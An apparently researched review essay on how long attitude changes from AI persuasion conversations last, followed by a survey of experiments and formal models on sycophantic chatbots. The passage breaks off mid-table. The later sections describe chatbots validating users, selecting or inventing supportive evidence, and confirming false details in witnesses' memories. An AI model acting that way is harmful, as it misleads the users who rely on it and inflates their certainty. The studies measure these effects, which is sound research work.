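Most of these studies have a single follow-up, so they don't show how attitudes changed in between. For *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Sheen (2025) followed up with the same people three times. In the first of two experiments, GPT-3.5 argued for a legal market in kidneys, which most economists support and most of the public does not. The control group wrote a short paragraph explaining their own view. The sample shrank from 632 Americans at the start to 499 after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

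The difference between the groups was 0.42 standard deviations right after the conversation. It fell to 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen weeks, and the last two differences were not statistically significant. The later differences were 62%, 33% and 31% of the initial one.

These shares are rough because people's answers were more spread out by the later follow-ups, so the same difference in points is smaller when expressed in standard deviations. On the nine-point scale that participants used, the treated group was just under 0.6 points more favorable right after the conversation than at the outset, and the control group had hardly moved. After eighteen weeks, the treated group was 0.32 points more favorable than at the outset, and the control group was 0.04 points less favorable. Measured in points, the share remaining after eighteen weeks would be about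 60%.

Sheen concludes that the change lasted eighteen weeks, because the treated participants were still significantly more favorable than before the conversation. That comparison leaves out the control group. When it is included, the data are compatible with no remaining effect. The thesis also reports that only arguments told as stories still worked after seven weeks. This is weak evidence of a real difference between stories and utilitarian arguments, because the effect of stories was just inside the usual threshold for significance and the effect of utilitarian arguments was just outside it.

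In the second experiment, GPT-4o argued about kidney markets or free trade and referred to the views of one of the two main American parties. The effect fell from 0.36 to 0.13 standard deviations in a week, so 36% of it remained, and it was no longer statistically significant. In the first experiment, 62% of the effect of a similar method remained after a week. Samples of several hundred people are evidently too small to estimate precisely how much of a modest immediate effect lasts.

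### Five to ten months later

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments on political attitudes with a much larger sample and a much longer interval. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals and then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

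The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers. Most of these people could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs were still more persuasive right after the conversation. Of the participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the type of persuader.

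When 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again in September 2026, 1.9 pp of AI's 12.9 pp effect remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (interval −1.1 to 1.9 pp) and was no longer detectable. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4 pp) but was still detectable.

The retention share was 14% for AI and 5% for the human persuaders, but these figures are too imprecise to show that people hold on to what an AI tells them for longer. Based on the ends of the intervals for the later effects, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for humans. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI kept at least as large a share. AI's remaining lead could simply reflect its larger initial effect.

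The remaining 1.9 pp is small next to 12.9 pp, but it is almost as large as the immediate effect on candidate preference in Lin and colleagues' study. Small average shifts can matter in a close vote, or when very many people use the same model. They are of little use for predicting any one user's view of a policy, which may change by much more than 2 points over ten months for other reasons.

The follow-up's design leaves some uncertainty. The researchers had not preregistered it, and they combined people from the first two experiments, who had typically had their conversation ten months earlier, with people from the third, for whom it was five months. The 1.9 pp is therefore an average over different intervals. Many participants had also taken part in several sessions, usually on different issues. A control participant for one proposal could have heard arguments about a related one in another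 session, which would tend to make the treatment and control groups more alike.

### Fast early loss and a slow tail

The table lists the results in order of time since the conversation. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale unless marked otherwise. SD means standard deviation.

| Study | Topic and comparison | Follow-up | People at follow-up | Effect at first → later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
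| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth toward transgender people; no chat | 1 week | 1,155 | 3.9 → 1.7 (n.s.) | 43% |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Agreement with transgender rights; no chat | 1 week | 1,155 | 0.088 → 0.087 SD (n.s.) | 99% |
| Sheen, second experiment | Kidney markets or free trade; writing task | 1 week | 678 | 0.36 → 0.13 SD (n.s.) | 36% |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets; writing task | 1 week | 499 | 0.42 → 0.26 SD | 62% |
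| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Leniency toward wrongdoing; neutral chat | 2 weeks | 47 | 0.47 → 0.47 on a 9-point scale | 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political issues; no persuasive chat | 1 month | British adults from the first experiment | about 10 → about 4 | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump; chat favoring the other candidate | about 6 weeks | about 1,940 | 2–3 → about 0.8 | 34% (regression) |
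| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets; writing task | 7 weeks | 449 | 0.42 → 0.14 SD (n.s.) | 33% |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets; writing task | 18 weeks | 350 | 0.42 → 0.13 SD (n.s.) | 31% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | British policies; neutral chat | 5–10 months | 2,782 in all groups | 12.9 → 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans | British policies; neutral chat | 5–10 months | 2,782 in all groups | 7.3 → 0.4 (n.s.) | 5% |

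The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most alike, since both measured the views of British adults on political issues before and after a persuasive text conversation. Together they allow a simple test of whether persuasion fades at a constant rate, as a radioactive substance does. Take 39%, the midpoint of the 2025 results, as the share that survives the first month. If every later month also preserved 39% of what was there at its start, the share left after n months would be 0.39 to the power of n:

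- after 2 months, 0.39² = 15%
- after 5 months, 0.39⁵ = 0.9%
- after 10 months, 0.39¹⁰ = 0.008%

If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, 12.9 pp would fall to about 0.001 pp in ten months, too little for any survey to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues instead found 1.9 pp. Even the lower end of their interval, 0.4 pp (3% of the immediate effect), is more than would remain after five months at that rate.

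The figures are consistent with each other if the effect fades more slowly after the first month. It falls from 100% to 39% in the first month, a loss of 61%. It then falls from 39% to 14% over the next nine months, a loss of about 11% of the remainder each month (or between 4% and 25%, if the share left after ten months was really between 26% and 3%). An effect with two parts could produce this curve. If 15% of it were permanent and the rest shrank by 72% a month, 39% would be left after one month and 15% after ten. Other combinations would fit equally well.

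This calculation combines experiments that used different models, issues and participants. The effects in the 2026 study may have been more durable from the start, in which case the true early decline would be slower. The two studies therefore only suggest that effects fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Sheen's first experiment also suggests this pattern, within one group of people. Measured in standard deviations, most of the decline occurred by the seventh week and almost none afterwards, but the later estimates are too uncertain to confirm the pattern.

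If the pattern is real, most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation would fade within a month, and much less would fade in each month after that. A developer that discovered a fault in its model six months after people had used it could not assume that the effect had vanished, even if an early follow-up had shown it falling quickly.

### Comparison with doorstep canvassing

Political scientists had found that conversations between people can have lasting effects before chatbots were able to converse. Their best-known method is deep canvassing, in which a trained canvasser talks with people at their front door, listens without judging, and invites them to reflect on their own experiences. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested brief doorstep conversations led by transgender and other canvassers, which reduced prejudice against transgender people for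 at least three months, as Crabtree and colleagues recount. Later studies found that similar conversations could also shift opinions on immigration.

Crabtree and colleagues modeled their chatbot on this method. They instructed GPT-4o to draw out the participant's values, avoid arguing, look for common ground and offer simulated personal stories. The topic was the same as in the 2016 experiment, but the effect on warmth shrank by more than half within a week.

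That contrast doesn't show that the change lasted because the persuader was human. The canvassers reached people at home, while the chatbot study's participants came from a commercial survey panel and most did not return. Canvassers could also tell true stories about their own lives. An effect still detectable after three months may have been much larger at first, so "at least three months" can't be converted into a retention share and compared with the chatbot's 43%.

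Hackenburg and colleagues tested professional canvassers and AI in the same experiment. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They moved attitudes by 6.9 pp right after the conversation, 5.9 pp less than AI did. But they had to type to strangers about policies that the debaters had picked, which removed most of the differences between canvassing and a text chat. The finding that nearly all of the human influence faded therefore applies to persuasion by text. It does not contradict the doorstep results, which were also measured much earlier, three months after the conversation rather than five to ten.

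## Why some changes last longer than others

In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, one conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months. But when British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, about three fifths of the change in their views disappeared within a month. Conversations in both cases took eight or nine minutes and relied on argument, so length and format don't explain the difference.

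Factual misconceptions fall somewhere in between. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment on psychology myths, belief fell by 35.1 pp more in the dialogue group than in the control group right after the session, and by 20.3 pp more two months later, which is a retention share of 58%. These figures are calculated from the averages for people who answered every survey. Two thirds of the drop in the difference between the groups came from the control group, where belief fell by 10 pp without any correction. In the dialogue group, belief rose again by only about 5 pp.

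### Facts

A debunking dialogue without facts loses most of its immediate effect. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of their 2024 dialogue at a time. Their first experiment included 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The table shows how far belief fell during the session.

| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
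| Standard version | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

In the last version, the model still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask a participant to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. This was the only version whose effect differed clearly from that of the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 pp, so some of the other features may have smaller effects.

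A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 percentage points after a full dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the participant's theory, and 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, which served as the control. After subtracting the control group's change, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

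Neither experiment measured how long the changes lasted, so it is unknown whether the small change produced by stories and emotional appeals would have faded faster than the larger change produced by evidence. The paper relies on the two-month follow-up from 2024 for data on persistence.

Facts are unlikely to explain why debunking lasts, because political persuasion also depends on them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation with an AI persuader. When they limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of elite debaters, it made about 12 claims and moved attitudes by 4.2 percentage points less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The standard debunking dialogue contained about 26 claims, by a somewhat different count. The political conversations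 were at least as full of facts, yet most of their effect had disappeared when the team recontacted participants.

Facts may have more lasting effects on some questions than on others. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens with the view that there is too much immigration. Evidence can answer the first directly, while the second may also depend on ideas about fairness, scarcity or national identity. Someone could accept every fact in a conversation about immigration and later return to their earlier priorities. That would explain why changes in policy attitudes fade faster, but Goel's experiment covered only beliefs that facts could correct. A proper test would track the same people's factual beliefs and policy attitudes on one topic for several weeks.

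### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated system that searched the web, and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of all claims accounted for 89%.

Participants had little sense of which persuaders were misleading them. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

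The researchers did not randomly assign accuracy, and these results concern the immediate effect. The results are no reason to expect true beliefs to last longer by default.

### Effortful thinking

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, predicts that attitudes last longer when they form through more elaboration, meaning mental engagement with a message. Elaboration is high on the "central route", where people put effort into weighing the arguments and come up with questions and objections. On the "peripheral route", people pay less attention and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

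This could explain why the effects of debunking last. Participants in the conspiracy study had to write why they believed their theory and then read a reply to those reasons, which may have made them think harder than people discussing a policy researchers had picked.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether interaction makes a message more persuasive. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their own views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

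- a single general message
- a single message adapted to the participant's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the first three did about equally well. The interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected it to have the largest effect and the general message the smallest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points between versions.

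That result counts against the idea that a short conversation persuades more because it makes people think. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes only right before and right after the messages, so the result does not test the prediction about durability. They also note that a chat is only one way to encourage thought, and that people may need more motivation than a survey gives them.

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer to testing this over time. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers reasoned that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of objections. People may also have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a peripheral cue. Either way, the AI's effect should have faded faster than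 the human persuaders'. It did not measurably do so, but the estimates of how much of each effect remained are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The test also assumes that people scrutinized the AI's messages less.

Corbett and Tangen suggest two possible explanations for the results on psychology myths. The dialogue may have worked by making people analyze their own reasoning. Alternatively, the chatbot's explanations may have felt truer because they were easy to follow, and that feeling may have worn off. They propose the second explanation because the chatbot's advantage over a textbook passage was no longer statistically significant after two months.

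The group averages give this account little support. Belief was 9.9 pp lower in the dialogue group than in the textbook group right after the session, 13.5 pp lower after ten days and 9.4 pp lower after two months. The gap narrowed after day ten, but only to about its initial size. The study can't show whether the two groups converged, because the interval for the two-month difference, adjusted for initial belief, runs from about −1 to 17 pp.

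Other findings fit the elaboration account without testing it. Mahjabin and Baten see the persistence of their effect on intellectual humility as consistent with more than a passing change in what people had in mind. But they compared their reflective conversations with an unrelated chat, not with an easier way of conveying the same ideas. *Just the facts* reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that debunking worked better on people who were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. This was also an immediate effect, and it was 3.7 percentage points larger for each standard deviation increase in that trait.

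### Forgetting

People may go back to an old belief because they forget the correction. If so, changes should last longest in people who remember the correction, and a reminder should help preserve or restore the effect.

In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false and 16 true claims. Of these participants, 410 then read a short text about each claim that said whether it was true, explained why and cited a reputable source. Everyone rated the claims again immediately and a month later. Both times, the 410 also reported whether they remembered each claim being presented as true or false.

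Belief in the false claims dropped after the corrections and partly recovered within a month. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation in how much of each person's drop had reversed. Forgetting a correction was four times as common after a month as at the start, while remembering a correction but rejecting it was no more common. Of the participants who believed the false claims after a month, 57% thought the researchers had presented those claims as true.

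These figures are correlations, so the causation could also run the other way. Someone who has gone back to believing a claim may assume that the researchers confirmed it. Experiments with reminders can help show the direction, because researchers decide at random who gets one.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five longitudinal experiments with 11,759 people. The experiments studied inoculation, which means warning people about misleading messages in advance and teaching them to recognize or rebut such messages. Three of the experiments tested whether a second session could strengthen inoculation's fading effect. In the last experiment, participants watched a video about emotionally manipulative language. Some watched a second video nine days later, and after 29 days the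 researchers tested how well participants could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

Without a second video, 78% of the original effect remained. A reminder of how the technique works brought this to 100%, while a warning about the threat of misinformation, without that reminder, brought it to 86%. The reminder also improved scores on a memory test, but the warning did not.

Showing the original video again improved memory at least as much as the reminder did, but only 86% of the effect remained, the same as after the warning. Across the experiments, memory was the best predictor of lasting effects, although better memory didn't reliably produce a proportionally larger effect.

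An experiment with a text about the scientific consensus on climate change had a similar result. Reading the text a second time after eight days clearly improved memory three weeks later. The effect on participants' estimates of the consensus was 0.48 standard deviations with the repetition and 0.28 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Maertens and colleagues also found that most of the fading happened early, as in ordinary forgetting. The follow-ups on political attitudes suggest the same pattern. Forgetting could also explain the contrast with conspiracy beliefs, if people remember a conversation about their own theory and their own reasons better than one about an assigned policy. That is plausible, but the memory experiments used short texts, games and videos instead of AI dialogues, and they did not compare topics people chose with topics researchers assigned.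 People can also keep a conclusion after forgetting the argument for it, so a lasting change doesn't prove they remember what the chatbot told them.

### Opposing messages

If hearing the old view defended again weakens a change of mind, the change should fade faster on contested topics and in people who follow the debate closely. Someone who has changed their mind about immigration will soon hear the other side again from politicians, the news or friends, while a person who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked may not hear that theory defended for months.

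A direct test of this explanation would vary what participants hear between the conversation and the follow-up. The available evidence only compares topics, and several of the comparisons don't fit it. Legal kidney markets are not an everyday political controversy, but the effect on support for them in Sheen's experiment shrank by about two thirds in seven weeks. The correction of psychology myths lost about two fifths of its effect in two months, even though political parties don't promote myths such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brain. Election fraud is among the most contested topics in American politics, but Republicans' confidence in elections rose durably after they received a large amount of accurate information. These studies differ in many other ways, so they weaken the explanation without ruling it out.

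Believers in a conspiracy theory may also hear from its active supporters more often than other people do. *Just the facts* found that the dialogue worked about as well on people who had often heard arguments against their theory as on those who had not. Even among participants who reported the most agreement with the theory from friends and family, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 pp more than an unrelated chat did.

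Both findings concern the moment right after the conversation. People surrounded by fellow believers are the most likely to hear the theory defended in the following weeks. If their belief in it returned faster than other people's, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

### Repetition

Researchers usually measure the effect of one conversation, but many people use chatbots every week. A second conversation could remind people of the first and sustain a change that would otherwise fade. Repetition affects how well the results apply to everyday use, although it cannot explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs and policy attitudes lasted for different lengths of time in these studies.

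A hypothetical calculation shows how much frequency could matter. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 pp, and 39% of the accumulated change remains after each month. A month after a single conversation, 3.9 pp would be left. With one conversation a month, the amount left just before the next one would level off at 6.4 pp (the value of x for which x = 0.39 × (x + 10)). With one a week, it would level off at about 41 pp. The last figure is almost certainly too high, because later conversations on the same topic will probably add less than the first. Still, a retention share from one conversation is little help in estimating the effect of regular use unless researchers also know how much each further conversation adds.

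Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on people who discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot every week for four weeks, the same rhythm as in the study by Carrillo and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four models, so the data can be used to compare models. Measuring what the extra conversations added would require a group randomly assigned to have only one conversation.

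The eight-week basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it tested occasional hints rather than a repeated full argument.

### Tested explanations and conjecture

Of these explanations, forgetting is the best supported by evidence collected over time. Researchers have strengthened the memory of randomly chosen participants and measured the results weeks later, though not after AI dialogues. The strong evidence that facts matter concerns the size of the immediate effect, not how long it lasts. The one indirect test of effortful thinking over several months went against the prediction but was too imprecise to reject it. For AI dialogues, it is still conjecture that opposing messages wear changes away, that repetition preserves them, or that changes in factual beliefs inherently last longer than changes in policy attitudes.

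These gaps are partly due to how researchers usually study persuasion. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that most experiments with language models treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude, measured with surveys before and after a conversation. A simple improvement would be to add a later follow-up to experiments that remove ingredients such as evidence or stories from a chatbot's messages. If the change produced by evidence lasted and the change produced by stories faded, facts would help explain how long a change in belief lasts as well as how large it is.

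## What a sycophantic model does to the beliefs it validates

Experiments show that validation from a sycophantic model can leave people more certain of a political view, or more convinced that they behaved well in a quarrel. The effect is large when compared with that of a critical chatbot, but smaller and sometimes absent when compared with that of a neutral chatbot or no conversation.

### Political attitudes

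*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version had instructions to affirm the participant's perspective, another to question it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

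People's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after talking with the validating chatbots, and less so after talking with the disagreeable ones. People who had talked with a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These effects came from chatbots instructed to validate. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

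The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which a sycophantic model often provides together. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

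On political topics, the part of sycophancy that changes attitudes is much like ordinary persuasion, in that the user hears a case for one side, the one they already support. Participants also had little reason to discount that case, because they saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Personal conflicts

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the chatbot usually has only their side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but eleven leading AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

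The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behavior or agreed with the forum's verdict. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who received critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

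| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

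The live chat is closest to everyday use, and it had the smallest effects. Even these may be smaller in more serious disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote in a preprint of the work that they deliberately chose ambiguous, relatively low-stakes conflicts, in which people's judgments can shift.

The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so none of the three experiments had a neutral condition. The gap of 1.04 points could therefore mean that the sycophantic model made people surer they were right, that the critical model made them less sure, or both. If the sycophantic model changed people's minds, that change may or may not fade after the model is fixed. If only the critical model did, users of the sycophantic one kept the opinion they came with and missed a correction.

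### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o answered without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any validating language. Their main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth had no AI conversations. In each problem, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

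The sycophantic chatbot left participants no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but more certain than the challenging one did. This suggests that challenge lowers certainty more than affirmation raises it. Certainty did not build up over the three weeks. The sycophantic and neutral groups also did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how favorably participants compared themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found inflated self-ratings.

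Certainty may still build up when a chatbot repeatedly validates the same belief. Participants chose from 16 topics, so they did not have to return to a belief the chatbot had affirmed in an earlier session. The chatbot also had no memory of previous sessions.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether affirmation turns users against the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were as willing to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues instead measured how right people felt, and compared affirmation with criticism. The findings are compatible, but together they suggest that the critical replies caused part of the effect on how right people felt.

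People in the neutral group leaned toward friends and family over the chatbot for personal advice, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three-week study. Satisfaction with real-world social contact, an exploratory measure, averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people.

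In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. These preferences could persist after the chatbot's sycophancy is corrected, so users might still bring it problems they would once have taken to a friend.

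### Compared with no conversation

A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a critical one and still leave people better informed than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans, who each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other was instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

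The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chatbot conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

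The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the conversation's moderating effect, but did not make people more extreme than they would have been without the conversation. The information the chatbot gave seems to explain much of this. People moved further from their leaning when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments, and a slanted answer can still contain both.

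Participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, about problems mostly new to them. The result may not apply to someone who asks about their marriage or a long-held political conviction, because they have more reason to defend their view. The conversations also made people more confident that they had chosen well, so a chatbot can raise someone's confidence while moving them away from their first idea.

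Sycophancy of this kind is still common. The team sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Validation can raise confidence even in someone who reasons without bias. Two formal models from 2026 show this for a Bayesian user, who revises a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The user's only mistake is thinking the chatbot picks its evidence impartially.

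*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation as a series of rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion on a question with two possible answers, and the chatbot looks at several relevant facts and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks this fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion. The user then updates their belief as if the chatbot had picked the fact at random.

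Suppose a man thinks a supplement might improve his sleep, and puts the probability at 50%. In truth, it does nothing. Studies of it are unreliable: each finds a benefit with a probability of 3/5 if the supplement works and 2/5 if it does not. (These are the probabilities that the researchers used in their simulations.) A randomly chosen study that finds a benefit should therefore multiply the odds that the supplement works by

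(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

One such study raises his confidence from 50% to 60%, and five in a row raise it to 88%. A study that finds no benefit divides the odds by 1.5.

He asks a chatbot about the supplement ten times, each time saying he thinks it works. Each time, the chatbot finds two new studies and tells him about one. The table shows his final belief if he receives the expected number of supportive replies.

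| How the chatbot chooses | Supportive replies out of ten | His belief after ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 31% |
| A supportive study whenever it finds one | 6.4 | 76% |
| Always supportive, with an invented study if necessary | 10 | 98% |

In the second row, the chatbot's statements are all true. His mistake is to treat each supportive study as a random pick, when the chatbot chose it from two. If the supplement does not work, both studies show no benefit 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so the chatbot finds a supportive one the other 64% of the time. If the supplement works, it finds one 84% of the time. A supportive reply should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.31. With ten studies to choose from each time, the multiplier would be 1.006, and a supportive reply would be almost no evidence that the supplement works.

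If he knew how the chatbot chose, the same ten replies would take him to about 24%. That is closer to the truth than he would get if the chatbot chose at random, because he could infer from an unsupportive reply that both studies had found no benefit. In the third row, he should ignore the replies and stay at 50%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, with a user whose opinion could change during the conversation. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial. The risk was measurably higher even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user each reduced the risk, but neither eliminated it. Warned users were at greatest risk from moderately sycophantic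 chatbots, because constant sycophancy is easier to detect.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot that makes up examples to fit whatever explanation the user currently favors. The average probability that users assign to each explanation does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user sees one confirming example after another and grows surer of their own explanation.

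They tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number is two higher than the last" will see 8-10-12 as confirmation, whereas learning that 2-8-14 also fits the rule would show that the guess is wrong. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

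| Examples the chatbot gave | Change in confidence | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on examples | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | −20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 | 29.5% |

Most wrong guesses persisted after people saw the ordinary chatbot's examples. Those examples raised people's confidence by about 5 points, while random examples lowered it by about 57. Most of the 62-point difference therefore came from the drop in confidence that random examples caused.

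It is unclear how closely real users resemble the trusting user in these models. Participants in the political experiments saw validating chatbots as unbiased. But in the decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which would make sense if they had learned from experience to discount flattery. The models also don't show how long the added confidence lasts, because the user in them is an ideal reasoner who forgets nothing.

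### After the conversations end

A literature search found no experiment that measured people's attitudes again after they stopped using a sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues took their measurements right after participants read the reply or finished the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues took theirs during or at the end of the three weeks of use.

The closest evidence concerns false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained false details. One question, for example, mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. A control group skipped these questions. The first group answered in a survey, the second answered a chatbot that followed a fixed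 script, and the third answered a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. If a participant accepted a false detail, the GPT-4 chatbot told them they were right and often elaborated.

Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 people took it again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that participants remembered as real.

| Group | Right after | One week later |
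|---|---|---|
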